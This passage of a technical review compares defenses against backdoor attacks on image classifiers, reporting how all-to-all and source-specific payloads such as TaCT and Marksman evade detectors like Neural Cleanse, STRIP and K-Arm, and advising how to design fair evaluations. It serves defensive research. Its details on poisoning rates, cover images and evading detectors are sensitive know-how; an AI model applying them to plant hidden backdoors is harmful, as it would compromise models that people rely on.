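Neural Cleanse has the same weakness on other datasets. *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) trained 280 backdoored classifiers on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Its all-to-all models used a random one-to-one mapping instead of the next-class rule. Neural Cleanse detected 85% of the all-to-one models on both GTSRB and Imagenette, but only 35% of the all-to-all models on GTSRB and 15% on Imagenette.

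On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse detected 55% of the all-to-one models and 30% of the all-to-all models. It also flagged 40% of the clean models, so an all-to-all model was no more likely to be flagged than a clean one. Half of the attacks used a large "X" pattern over the whole image, which Neural Cleanse was not designed to find. This may explain its weak all-to-one result on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't explain the lower detection rate for all-to-all models, because both groups had the same mix of triggers on that dataset.

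### Poisoned images that the network learns quickly

Early in training, ABL compares the loss on each training image, a measure of how far the network's prediction is from the label. It sets aside the 1% of images that look most like poisoned data because their loss falls fastest, and later makes the network unlearn them. V&B also relies on poisoned images being quick to learn, but it uses a poisoned model to help train a clean one on the same data.

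An all-to-all network has to recognize the object as well as the trigger, so it can't learn the backdoor much faster than the ordinary task. Wang and colleagues tracked the loss on clean and poisoned images and found that the loss on poisoned images fell rapidly early on only when the attack had one target. With ten targets, the loss was higher on poisoned images than on clean ones.

This explanation fits V&B well, since its ASR rose from 4.6% with two targets to 58.9% with five and about 85% with eight or ten. It fits ABL less well, because ABL had already failed with two targets, leaving an ASR of 86.0%. If both defenses depend on the same difference in learning speed, something else in their design must account for the 81-point gap between them at two targets.

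ABL's results also depend heavily on the poisoning rate. At 0.2%, it left an ASR of only 2.3% to 3.6% for all four payloads with more than one target. For all-to-all, the ASR after ABL rose from 2.3% at a poisoning rate of 0.2% to 10.3% at 0.4%, 44.1% at 0.6% and 79.0% at 5%. The attack was weaker at low rates even without a defense, with an all-to-all ASR of 43.8% at 0.2%, but ABL still removed nearly all of the backdoor at that rate. An all-to-all payload therefore doesn't defeat ABL in general.

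One possible reason is that ABL sets aside only 1% of the training set, which is 500 images for CIFAR-10. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, only 100 images are poisoned, and ABL could set aside all of them. At 5%, 2,500 are poisoned, so at least 2,000 must stay in the training data. A backdoor that the network has barely learned may also be easier to erase. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

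Wang and colleagues reduced the learning rate of ABL's unlearning step because the original value badly damaged the accuracy of clean models. A higher value might have removed more of the all-to-all backdoor, but the loss of accuracy would make the defense less useful.

### Predictions that survive scaling

SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC look for triggered images by checking whether predictions change under distortion. SCALE-UP multiplies the image's pixel values, and IBD-PSC amplifies the parameters of the batch-normalization layers, which control the scale of the signals passing through the network. Predictions for clean images tend to change under these distortions, while predictions for images with an all-to-one trigger tend to stay the same.

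In an all-to-one model, the trigger alone determines the label. In an all-to-all model, the label also depends on the image's original class, so a distortion that stops the network from recognizing a cat also stops it from giving the wrong label assigned to cats. Wang and colleagues describe this as weaker overfitting to the trigger. As they amplified more layers, the model's predictions on poisoned images remained stable only when the attack had one target. They did not repeat the measurement for SCALE-UP, but expected the same explanation to apply.

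SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC both became less effective as the number of targets grew, although SCALE-UP was already much weaker with two targets. Part of the decline may come from the repair step that the researchers added. Each detector flagged only 1% of the training images, so even a perfect one would have caught at most 500 of the 2,500 poisoned images.

This limit may weaken defenses more when the payload is label-specific. In an all-to-one attack, all 500 images have the same wrong label, and unlearning them may weaken the backdoor for every class. In an all-to-all attack, the 500 images would be split between ten source classes, leaving about 50 examples of each wrong label. Scoring SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC by how many triggered images they detect would avoid the problem.

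IBD-PSC reduced the ASR of all-to-all backdoors by about a fifth at a poisoning rate of 0.2%, to 35.0%, and by about a sixth at 5%, to 72.5%. The final ASR was lower at 0.2% mainly because the attack was already weaker before the defense was applied.

### Neurons that only the backdoor uses

Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, on the theory that the backdoor uses them and ordinary classification does not. Wang and colleagues argue that this separation disappears when X is greater than 1, because a backdoor that depends on the original class shares neurons with ordinary classification.

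Their results only partly support the argument. All-to-all should be at least as hard for Fine-Pruning as a payload with two targets, but the defense left an ASR of 5.8% for all-to-all, which has ten targets, and 79.3% for the two-target payload. The attacks also differed in their mappings, since only all-to-all used the next-class rule. At lower poisoning rates, Fine-Pruning left a higher ASR for all-to-all, 23.1% at a rate of 0.2% and 44.6% at 0.6%.

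The implementation of Fine-Pruning may also have affected these results. Wang and colleagues used 10,000 clean images and pruned 20% of the channels in what they call the second layer. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) instead describes pruning the last convolutional layer until accuracy on clean images drops noticeably, then fine-tuning the network.

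Wu and Wang's own method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), provides the clearest evidence that changing the payload need not weaken a defense. It looks for neurons that are sensitive to small changes in their own weights:

1. The defender multiplies each neuron's weights and bias by factors close to 1, choosing the factors that cause the most errors on clean images. Backdoored models make errors more readily than clean ones under this treatment.
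2. Each neuron has a mask value between 0 and 1, which scales its weights. The defender adjusts the masks so that the network stays accurate on clean images both with and without the harmful changes.
3. The defender removes every neuron whose mask falls below a threshold, which was 0.2 in the main experiments.

If m is the set of masks, the second step minimizes

α × (loss with masks m) + (1 − α) × (worst loss with masks m and weight changes of at most ε).

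A small α puts more weight on resisting the changes. Wu and Wang used α = 0.2, ε = 0.4 and only 500 clean CIFAR-10 images. They tested one-target and all-to-all versions of the input-aware attack, whose trigger differs from image to image. The figures below are averages over five runs.

| Defense | ASR, one target | ASR, all-to-all | Clean accuracy, one target | Clean accuracy, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
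| None | 98.5% | 92.9% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| Fine-tuning, lower learning rate | 1.0% | 1.4% | 88.7% | 89.1% |
| Fine-Pruning | 20.7% | 32.4% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| Mode connectivity repair | 30.2% | 35.2% | 86.3% | 84.5% |
| ANP | 0.9% | 0.9% | 92.6% | 92.8% |

Fine-Pruning and mode connectivity repair, which chooses a new model from a path between two backdoored ones, did somewhat worse against all-to-all payloads than against all-to-one. ANP worked equally well against both, as did ordinary fine-tuning, although fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by about five percentage points.

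Wu and Wang first noticed the sensitivity in models with a single target class. When they changed the weights, most of the resulting errors were predictions of that class. An all-to-all model has no single class to favor, so ANP's success on such models suggests that it removes neurons that respond to the trigger, which both payloads need. If so, ANP depends less on the payload than its original motivation implies.

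These results don't refute those of Wang and colleagues, who used different attacks, triggers and defense settings. A direct comparison would require running ANP on their white-square models. Wu and Wang don't report how many triggered images returned to their correct class.

### Source-specific backdoors

*Demon in the Variant*, by Tang and colleagues, studies the targeted contamination attack (TaCT), the source-specific attack that BackdoorBench's code now includes.

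Poisoning images from a single class is not enough to create such a backdoor. Tang and colleagues added the trigger to 200 images of one kind of German traffic sign and relabeled them as the target. The trained model then sent 54.6% of triggered images to the target, whatever sign they showed. To prevent this, TaCT also adds correctly labeled triggered images from other classes, as the TrojAI team did. Tang and colleagues call these cover images. When attack images made up 2% of the training data and cover images 1%, the trigger worked on 98.0% of images from the source class and caused errors on 4.7% of images from other classes.

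The researchers then trained 1,376 models on GTSRB, with 32 triggers for each possible target class. Neural Cleanse flagged the true target in only 89 of them, or 6.5%. It also flagged 5.4% of the classes that were not targets, so being the target made almost no difference to whether a class was flagged.

They also tested defenses that look for the trigger's effect on images or on the network's internal activity:

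- STRIP overlays other images on the input. If the prediction stays the same, the input probably contains a trigger.
- SentiNet cuts out the part of the image that determines the prediction and pastes it onto other images to see whether they change class too.
- Activation Clustering takes the network's internal activity for all images labeled as one class and tries to separate it into a clean and a poisoned group.

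STRIP, SentiNet and Activation Clustering all worked well against backdoors that affect every class but poorly against TaCT, whose trigger is source-specific, meaning it works only on images from chosen classes. Such a trigger usually has no effect when STRIP blends the input with an image from another class or SentiNet pastes the trigger onto other images. SentiNet failed even though Tang and colleagues gave it the exact trigger. TaCT also made the model's activations on poisoned images more similar to those on clean images from the target class, so Activation Clustering had no clear groups to separate.

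The number of classes affected how badly STRIP failed. With its threshold set to catch 95% of triggered images, STRIP wrongly flagged 21.6% of clean images on CIFAR-10 and 75.4% on GTSRB. A random overlay comes from the source class about one time in ten on CIFAR-10, but only one in 43 on GTSRB. When all overlays came from the source class, the GTSRB figure fell to 54.2%, still far too high for practical use.

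Removing the backdoor was no easier. In 100 experiments on CIFAR-10, one repair method reduced TaCT's average ASR from 76% to 74%, and another from 98% to 92%.

Tang and colleagues developed SCAn, which detects these backdoors by comparing the classes with one another. It assumes that images vary in similar ways within every clean class, for example in lighting or angle, and checks whether one class looks like a mixture of two groups. At the same 95% detection rate, it wrongly flagged 0.15% of classes on GTSRB and none on CIFAR-10. SCAn needs the poisoned training data or a supply of triggered inputs, so entrants could not use it in a competition like TrojAI, where they receive only a model and a few clean images.

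### The cost of searching every pair

With K classes, searching every source–target pair takes K(K − 1) searches instead of K, or 600 instead of 25 for the largest models in Round 2 of TrojAI. Round 2 allowed 24 hours for 144 test models, or ten minutes per model, which would have left one second for each pair in a 25-class model. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning a Round 2 model with 23 classes in 15 hours.

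K-Arm covers both kinds of search without running every search to completion. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each possible target is an arm, and so is each source–target pair, which makes K + K(K − 1) = K² arms for K classes, or 625 for 25 classes.

K-Arm first discards unpromising arms. It keeps a source-target pair only if the model ranks the target among the top quarter of classes for at least 90% of clean images from the source. It then gives each remaining arm two rounds of optimization. After that, it usually continues with the arm whose trigger is smallest or has been shrinking fastest, but 30% of the time it picks an arm at random, so that arms that progress slowly at first can still be optimized further.

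A final check deals with classes that look alike. If a small change turns one sign into another and a similarly small change turns it back, the two signs probably resemble each other, whereas a planted backdoor usually works in one direction. On the Round 2 training models, excluding those with filter triggers, this check and the initial screening together raised K-Arm's accuracy from 76% to 89% and cut the average time from 33 minutes to under six. An attacker could try to exploit the check by planting a payload that swaps two classes, since a small trigger would then work in both directions.

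K-Arm had an AUROC of 90% on the Round 2 test server across all trigger types. Shen and colleagues do not separate their TrojAI results by payload. But if NIST used one, two and all source classes equally often, the earlier calculation for that round implies an average AUROC of at least 85% on the source-specific models.

A smaller test on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, does separate the payloads. One group had seven models with backdoors that affected all classes, the other had six with source-specific backdoors, and each also included seven clean models. The best version of K-Arm classified every model in both groups correctly, but its average scan time was 224 seconds for the first group and about 4,000 for the second. Another detector, ABS, which looks for neurons that can force a particular class, also classified every model correctly, but its time per model rose from 4,900 seconds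 to 389,000, or four and a half days. The groups were small, though, and the attacks differed in more than their payload.

Xiang and colleagues found that K-Arm detected every all-to-one model on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but only 45% of the all-to-all models on CIFAR-10 and 75% on GTSRB. One reason may be that K-Arm accepts a trigger only if it works on more than 99% of the images in the search. All-to-all backdoors often work less reliably than that, so K-Arm could reject even the real trigger.

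UMD, the method Xiang and colleagues propose, relies on the fact that all the class pairs in an all-to-all backdoor share one trigger. It recovers a trigger for each pair and tries it on the others. If the trigger that turns class 3 into class 4 also turns class 7 into class 8, both pairs probably belong to the same backdoor. UMD groups the pairs whose triggers work for one another and tests whether the group's triggers are unusually small.

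This grouping step helps avoid false alarms. When Xiang and colleagues searched every pair on CIFAR-10 but used an ordinary outlier test instead, they detected all the label-specific models but also flagged all ten clean ones. The full method detected 75% to 100% of the backdoored models for every payload and dataset, and correctly cleared 80% to 90% of the clean models. It still needs all K(K − 1) searches, followed by many more quick checks between pairs (600 × 599 = 359,400 for 25 classes).

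Meta-classifiers avoid the search, but they have to be trained on models that resemble the ones they will classify. Xiang and colleagues tested a meta-classifier developed by Xu and colleagues. It detected none of the all-to-all models on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB, but it was already weak on all-to-one models, detecting only 45% on CIFAR-10 and 25% on GTSRB. Xiang and colleagues argue that no training set can cover every possible mapping. A meta-classifier might still learn features common to all mappings, so these results are better evidence about this detector than about meta-classifiers in general.

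### Results by defense and payload

The table uses three measures. Arrows show ASR on CIFAR-10 before and after a defense. Wang and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 5% in these tests unless the table gives another rate. "False alarms" is the share of clean classes or images that a detector flags on GTSRB when it catches 95% of the poisoned ones. "Detected" is the share of backdoored CIFAR-10 models that a detector finds. Only figures with the same measure and source are comparable.

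| Defense | Assumption | All-to-one result | Label-specific result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | One class has an unusually small trigger | 97% → 6% | All-to-all: 87% → 86% | Wang and colleagues |
| ABL | The network learns poisoned images faster | 97% → 2% | All-to-all: 87% → 79%; at 0.2% poisoning, 44% → 2% | Wang and colleagues |
| V&B | The network learns poisoned images faster | 97% → 1% | Two targets: 89% → 5%; all-to-all: 87% → 85% | Wang and colleagues |
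| SCALE-UP | Predictions survive changes in pixel values | 97% → 12% | All-to-all: 87% → 73% | Wang and colleagues |
| IBD-PSC | Predictions survive changes in network parameters | 97% → 1% | Two targets: 89% → 6%; all-to-all: 87% → 73% | Wang and colleagues |
| Fine-Pruning | The backdoor has its own neurons | 97% → 1% | Two targets: 89% → 79%; all-to-all: 87% → 6% | Wang and colleagues |
| Fine-Pruning, input-aware attack | The backdoor has its own neurons | 98% → 21% | All-to-all: 93% → 32% | Wu and Wang |
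| ANP, input-aware attack | Backdoor neurons are sensitive to weight changes | 98% → 1% | All-to-all: 93% → 1% | Wu and Wang |
| STRIP | The trigger works on mixed images | False alarms: 1.8% | Source-specific: 75.4% | *Demon in the Variant* |
| SentiNet | The trigger works when pasted elsewhere | False alarms: 0.1% | Source-specific: 82.6% | *Demon in the Variant* |
| Activation Clustering | Poisoned images form a separate group | False alarms: 0% | Source-specific: 77.5% | *Demon in the Variant* |
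| SCAn | Clean classes vary in similar ways | False alarms: 0% | Source-specific: 0.15% | *Demon in the Variant* |
| Meta-classifier | Training models resemble the tested ones | Detected: 45% | All-to-all: 0% | Xiang and colleagues |
| K-Arm | A small trigger exists for some target or pair | Detected: 100% | All-to-all: 45% | Xiang and colleagues |
| UMD | Backdoored pairs share a trigger | Detected: 90% | All-to-all: 95% | Xiang and colleagues |

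## Adding label-specific payloads to an evaluation

An evaluator who has tested a defense on all-to-one backdoors can often reuse the code for other payloads and change only the labels on the poisoned images. Making the results comparable takes more work, since a defense can look strong on a new payload just because the attack barely worked or because the scoring code still checked for a single target class.

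### Choosing the payloads

A reasonable set of payloads for a ten-class dataset such as CIFAR-10 includes all-to-one backdoors with a few different targets, the usual all-to-all shift to the next class, several source–target pairs, and a payload with an intermediate number of targets, such as five. The intermediate payload matters because a defense can work against both all-to-one and all-to-all backdoors but fail in between, as Fine-Pruning did with two targets in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

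The result for one pair of classes may not be typical. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested a source-specific attack on a classifier for 20 ImageNet categories, using ten randomly chosen source–target pairs. The ASR averaged 69.3%, with a spread of 14.8 percentage points. If that spread is a standard deviation, the ASR for a single random pair would typically differ from the average over all pairs by about 15 points, while the mean of ten pairs would differ by about five.

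*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) found that two earlier papers had each tested their attacks largely or entirely on one pair of classes. One of these attacks succeeded 80% of the time on its original pair and 92% of the time on random pairs, so the original pair had understated its success rate. The 2020 paper's benchmark draws classes at random with a fixed seed, so that every method is tested on the same draws, and runs 100 trials per experiment. The same approach works for backdoors, although neither of the earlier attacks used a trigger.

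The choice of source and target classes matters less in some settings. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) covers models that label every region of an image. When the researchers kept "car" as the source class and varied the target, the attack still worked on more than 91% of poisoned samples. Changing the classes hardly affected performance on clean images, so an evaluator can't use clean accuracy to tell whether the attack worked for a particular pair.

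One all-to-all mapping is also a small sample of the possible mappings. The next-class shift depends on the order of the class names, which is alphabetical in CIFAR-10, so cats become deer and trucks become airplanes. Wang and colleagues trained models with 200 random two-target mappings and found that the attack tended to work better when each group contained similar classes (a correlation of 0.51). With all-to-all mappings, it tended to work better when source and target classes were dissimilar, but they describe that correlation as not statistically significant.

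The mapping can also change a defense's results. At a poisoning rate of 0.4%, the average ASR after Fine-Pruning was 29.6% for the next-class shift and 60.0% for an all-to-all mapping that Wang and colleagues optimized. The next-class results varied widely between runs, so the true gap may be smaller. But a real attacker could use the better mapping, so an evaluator should include at least one random mapping and, if possible, one optimized for the attacker.

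### Attacks with no fixed mapping

In Marksman, the attacker picks the target class for each image at run time, so no function G(y) describes the payload. Doan and colleagues therefore tested each image with every class except its own as the target, which took nine triggered copies of every test image in a ten-class dataset. At a poisoning rate of 10%, Marksman succeeded almost every time for every CIFAR-10 target. A simpler attack with a separate patch for each target averaged 48.7% success, ranging from 36% to 74% across targets.

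Marksman also stayed below the detection threshold of Neural Cleanse on all four datasets in the study. The attack normally requires control over training, but Doan and colleagues also tested a trained trigger generator that they used only to poison the training data of new networks. The attack still succeeded on at least 99% of attempts on CIFAR-10 and the German traffic sign dataset.

Other attacks achieve similar control by poisoning data alone. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) gives each ImageNet class a 30-bit code based on its visual features and draws the code on the image as a black-and-white grid. Similar classes have similar codes, so learning one trigger helps the network learn others. With 2,000 poisoned images, or 0.16% of the training data, the attack averaged an ASR of 80.1% over 1,000 target classes. *IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026)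 reports an ASR of up to 91.3% on the same dataset with triggers that people can't see, and poisoning rates as low as 0.16%.

These attacks belong in an evaluation if the defender is worried about them, but their results need to be in separate rows from those for label-specific payloads.

### Keeping the comparison fair

When comparing payloads, the evaluator should keep the trigger, dataset and network architecture the same. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) did this with two groups of 25 CIFAR-10 models, using a faint chessboard pattern as the trigger. In one group, the researchers poisoned 1,000 images of automobiles and labeled them as trucks. In the other, they poisoned 100 images from each of the nine non-target classes. The undefended ASRs were close, at 97.4% and 99.0%.

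Neural Cleanse detected every model in the nine-source group but only 16% of the single-source models. Neural Cleanse is poorly suited to patterns that cover the whole image, so without the nine-source group, a reader might have blamed the trigger for the low detection rate. However, the single-source group used only one pair of classes, so the 16% may not be typical of source-specific backdoors.

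Triggers can also interact with payloads. In tests with five target classes, Wang and colleagues found that patch triggers reached an ASR of about 90%, while triggers blended into the whole image stayed below 80% at the same poisoning rate. They suggest that blending obscures features the network needs to identify the source class. An evaluator who uses two triggers should therefore test every payload with both. Testing all-to-one with a patch and all-to-all with a blended pattern would confuse the effect of the trigger with the effect of the payload.

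The evaluator then has to decide what "equally strong" means. They can use the same poisoning rate for every payload. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) did this with 10% of the data poisoned, and found all-to-all attacks harder to defend against than all-to-one. This measures what an attacker can achieve by poisoning a fixed share of the training data. But label-specific backdoors are harder to learn, so at a low poisoning rate the final ASR may be low because the attack was weak, even if the defense had no effect.

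Alternatively, the evaluator can match the undefended ASR by training models at several poisoning rates and picking, for each payload, the rate that brings it closest to a common ASR. This measures whether a defense handles one payload worse than another when both backdoors work equally well before the defense is applied.

Matching by ASR usually means weakening the all-to-one attack. In *WaNet* (2021), for example, the ASR of an all-to-all attack was as low as 78.6% on one dataset, although the models remained accurate on clean images. Matching can require very different poisoning rates. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, all-to-one at a rate of 0.2% had nearly the same undefended ASR as all-to-all at 5%, which used 25 times as many poisoned images. This difference matters for a defense such as ABL, whose results depend heavily on the poisoning rate.

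The best solution is to train three groups of models:

- all-to-all at the full poisoning rate;
- all-to-one at the same rate;
- all-to-one at a lower rate, chosen so that its ASR matches that of the all-to-all group.

If a defense removes both kinds of all-to-one backdoor but not the all-to-all one, the poisoning rate and the attack's initial strength are unlikely to explain the failure. The weakened group is important because weak backdoors may be hard to remove whatever their payload. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) points out that widely studied attacks have a high ASR, which has influenced how researchers design and evaluate defenses. If a defense fails on the weakened all-to-one models, it has a problem with weak backdoors, and its failure on all-to-all models may have nothing to do with the payload.

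Source-specific attacks require two more decisions. The first is whether to match the total number of poisoned images or the number per source class. At a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, an all-to-all attack poisons 2,500 images, or 250 per class. Taking all 2,500 from one class would match the total but give that class ten times as many poisoned images.

The second decision is how many correctly labeled cover images to add. In one *Demon in the Variant* experiment, attack images made up 2% of the training data and cover images 0.1%. The trigger worked on 97% of images from the source class, but also on 12.1% of images from other classes. *CASSOCK* (2022) reports that adding more cover images makes the trigger less effective on other classes, but also on the source classes. Evaluators should choose the number of cover images before running any defense and report it with the number of poisoned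 images.

The number of poisoned examples is more informative than the percentage when datasets differ in size. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* kept the poisoned share at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 to 50,000 images. One attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, and another's rose from 6% to 92%.

### Scoring each source class

For each source class y, the evaluator adds the trigger to test images of that class and counts how many the model labels as G(y). The payload's ASR is the average over its source classes. For all-to-all, the scoring code has to compute a different expected label for each class. WaNet does this by replacing its fixed target with (y+1) mod K.

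Source-specific attacks also need the right denominator. All-to-one code normally averages over every class except the target. Suppose a ten-class model has one source class and one target class. The trigger works on 95% of images from the source class and sends 2% of images from each of the other eight classes to the target. The all-to-one code would report an ASR of

(95% + 8 × 2%) / 9 = 12.3%.

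A suite that discards attacks with an ASR below, say, 80% would discard this one, even though it does almost exactly what the attacker wants. The same filter would keep a badly made version whose trigger also works on 90% of images from the other eight classes, because its average ASR is 90.6%. That version is close to all-to-one, so the filter would leave the suite with "source-specific" attacks that hardly depend on the source class.

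Some published attacks are as precise as the one in the example. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) describes a source-specific backdoor in a face-recognition model. With ten cover images, the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered images of the chosen person and 1.7% of triggered images of other people.

Separate figures also show when attacks are less precise than their name suggests. *T-Backdoor* (2026) tests source-specific attacks on spiking neural networks, which process data as brief pulses. With three source classes and three kinds of trigger, the ASR was between 79% and 84%, but the trigger also worked on 27% to 41% of inputs from classes the attacker meant to leave unaffected. The paper concludes that its training method needs further changes for this setting.

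An evaluator should set two thresholds in advance, such as an attack success rate of at least 90% on the source classes and at most 5% on other classes. It also helps to report how many models fail each threshold, because readers can't tell how hard the payload was to plant if the evaluator quietly retrains failed models until they pass.

An average ASR can hide failures on individual classes even when the denominator is right. One of the attacks that Doan and colleagues compared with Marksman averaged 34% on MNIST, but its ASR ranged from 0.6% for one target class to 95.4% for another. An all-to-all backdoor could be just as uneven across source classes, so the evaluator should report the lowest and highest per-class ASRs along with the mean.

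Even a clean model would classify some triggered images as the target class, particularly when the source and target classes look alike. The evaluator can measure how often this happens by running the same triggered test images through a clean model. If the clean model mistakes 8% of triggered cats for dogs, an ASR of 8% after a defense may mean that the defense has removed the backdoor completely.

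### Checking where triggered images go

After a defense lowers ASR, triggered images can still get the wrong label. If a repaired model classifies stop signs with a sticker as yield signs instead of the attacker's target, speed-limit signs, the ASR on those images is zero but every prediction is wrong.

Robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model classifies correctly, catches this. Wu and colleagues note that ASR and robust accuracy can't add up to more than 100%. The remainder is the share of triggered images that end up in a third class:

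third-class share = 100% − ASR − robust accuracy.

If a defense lowers ASR from 90% to 10% but raises robust accuracy only from 4% to 35%, the share of triggered inputs classified as neither the true class nor the attacker's target grows from 6% to 55%. Wu and colleagues describe the defender's goal as raising robust accuracy by as much as ASR falls.

*BAN* (2024) shows why this check is needed. It tested defenses on three all-to-all attacks, and its own method reduced the ASR from 85–92% to below 1.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 18.0%, 3.7% and 1.6%, so fine-tuning is a useful baseline for any evaluation of all-to-all backdoors. But the results table gives only clean accuracy and ASR, so it doesn't show how many triggered images the repaired models classified correctly.

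For source-specific backdoors, the evaluator should calculate robust accuracy on the source classes alone. In the ten-class example above, the model might correctly classify 4% of triggered images from the source class and 90% from each of the other eight non-target classes. Robust accuracy averaged over all nine classes would be 80% before any defense, so even a complete repair would appear to make little difference.

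Robust accuracy also has an upper limit, because a trigger can cover part of the object and some classes are hard to recognize even without a trigger. In the *T-Backdoor* experiments, accuracy on clean images was 67% to 68% overall but only 50% to 54% in the three source classes, which may have been harder to recognize. A clean model's accuracy on the same triggered images is a fair upper limit for the repaired model.

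### Tuning the defense

A defense tuned for all-to-one backdoors may need different settings for other payloads. But if the evaluator tries several settings on the all-to-all test models and reports the best result, that result depends on information a real defender wouldn't have, since someone checking an unknown model doesn't know whether it has a backdoor or which kind.

An evaluator can use clean models to set a detector's threshold so that it flags a fixed share of them, such as 5%, then apply that threshold to every payload. The Neural Cleanse results in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* show why this is necessary. Changing how the method measured trigger size raised its detection rate on the single-source chessboard models from 16% to 64%. But it also raised the share of clean models flagged from 16% to 28%, so part of the improvement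 came from flagging more models of every kind. With only 25 clean models, each false alarm adds four percentage points to the false-alarm rate, so setting a reliable 5% threshold requires many more. The clean models used for tuning should also be different from those used to report false alarms.

If methods that repair models were judged only by how little they damage clean models, a method that changes nothing would do best. The evaluator can instead set a limit, such as a loss of two percentage points of clean accuracy, and use the strongest setting that stays within it. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they lowered ABL's learning rate. The setting should then stay the same for every payload.

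The evaluator also has to decide what information to give the defense. *BAN* tests FeatureRE, which assumes a single target class, with class 0 as the target for all three all-to-all attacks. FeatureRE left the ASR almost unchanged, between 84% and 92%. This shows that the method doesn't work when a user wrongly assumes an all-to-one backdoor, but not how well it would do if it searched for triggers for every class in turn. That would be a modified defense, which the evaluator would need to list under its own name and tune again on clean models.

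### A sample results table

All the numbers in the table below are invented. They describe an imaginary repair method tested on CIFAR-10 models with the same architecture and patch trigger. The evaluator trained each model with three random seeds. Arrows show results before and after the defense. ASR and robust accuracy cover only the source classes. The last column shows how often the model classified triggered images from other non-target classes as the target class.

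| Payload | Poisoned images | Clean accuracy | ASR | Range of ASR after defense | Robust accuracy | Other classes sent to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean models) | 0 | 92% → 90% | – | – | – | – |
| All-to-one, three targets | 2,500 | 92% → 90% | 97% → 2% | 0–6% | 3% → 88% | – |
| All-to-one, three targets, weakened | 100 | 92% → 91% | 87% → 4% | 1–9% | 12% → 86% | – |
| All-to-all, next class | 2,500 | 92% → 90% | 87% → 72% | 66–79% | 5% → 19% | – |
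| All-to-all, two random mappings | 2,500 | 92% → 90% | 85% → 58% | 24–81% | 6% → 27% | – |
| Five targets, three random mappings | 2,500 | 92% → 90% | 88% → 41% | 5–83% | 5% → 44% | – |
| Source-specific, ten pairs | 250, plus 250 cover images | 92% → 90% | 95% → 11% | 0–46% | 4% → 38% | 2% → 1% |

The imaginary method removes both versions of the all-to-one backdoor but leaves most of the next-class backdoor in place, even though one all-to-one version has the same poisoning rate as the next-class backdoor and the other has the same initial ASR. The average for five targets hides large differences between models, whose ASR after the defense ranges from 5% to 83%. In the source-specific row, the repaired models classify only 38% of triggered source images correctly and assign 51% to a third class, so the defense would look successful if the evaluator reported only ASR.

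## Judging a published score by the payloads behind it

A detection score is an average over the backdoored models in a test, so it depends on which payloads the evaluators included and how many models had each one. Suppose a share sₚ of the backdoored models have payload p, and a detector finds a fraction dₚ of them. Adding up over all the payloads in the test, its overall detection rate is

D = Σ sₚ × dₚ.

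Take a hypothetical detector that finds 95% of all-to-one backdoors and 40% of source-specific ones. On a test that contains only all-to-one backdoors, it scores 95%. If two thirds of the backdoors are source-specific, it scores

(1/3 × 95%) + (2/3 × 40%) = 58.3%.

These scores differ only because the mix of payloads changed, but a reader who found them in two papers might attribute the difference to the datasets or the triggers.

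Accuracy makes the gap look smaller because it also counts clean models. If half of the models are clean and the detector correctly clears 90% of them, its accuracy is 92.5% on the all-to-one test and 74.2% on the mixed one. The gap is then 18 percentage points instead of 37, although the detector misses just as many backdoors.

### Working backward from a score

The lower limit on a detector's AUROC in Round 2 of TrojAI has an equivalent for detection rates. If s is the share of backdoors that are source-specific, the detector must find at least

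(D − (1 − s)) / s

of the source-specific ones. With an overall detection rate of 90%, this minimum is 70% if a third of the backdoors are source-specific. If only a tenth are, the minimum is zero, and the detector may have missed every one of them.

When a benchmark suite averages over a long list of attacks, each attack is likely to make up a small share of the score. Suppose BackdoorBench added TaCT, the source-specific attack, to the 12 attacks in its published results and weighted all 13 equally. A defense that failed completely against TaCT would lose less than eight points from its average, so the ranking would hardly reflect the added variety.

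### How the mix changes a ranking

Now compare the hypothetical detector, A, with a second one, B, which finds 80% of all-to-one backdoors and 70% of source-specific ones.

| Share of backdoors that are source-specific | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 80% |
| One third | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| One half | 67.5% | 75% |
| Two thirds | 58.3% | 73.3% |

A wins if fewer than a third of the backdoors are source-specific, and B wins if more than a third are.

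Published rankings can reverse in the same way. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Xiang and colleagues, K-Arm detected 100% of the all-to-one models and 45% of the all-to-all models, while UMD detected 90% and 95%. K-Arm would therefore rank first on a test with only all-to-one models, but UMD would rank first if more than a sixth of the backdoored models were all-to-all.

The choice of label-specific payload can also change which defense scores better. In the white-square experiment by Wang and colleagues, IBD-PSC and Fine-Pruning were almost equally good against the all-to-one backdoor. If a benchmark averaged that result with the two-target result, IBD-PSC would score much better, with an average ASR of 3% against 40% for Fine-Pruning. If it used the all-to-all result instead of the two-target one, Fine-Pruning would score much better, with 4% against 37% for IBD-PSC.

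The right mix depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who wants to predict how many backdoors a detector will catch in practice needs to know how common each payload is among real attacks, which is hard to find out. An attacker who knows the defense can choose the payload it handles worst, so for a reader worried about such an attacker, the lowest dₚ is a better guide than the average. By that measure B is better, at 70% against 40%.

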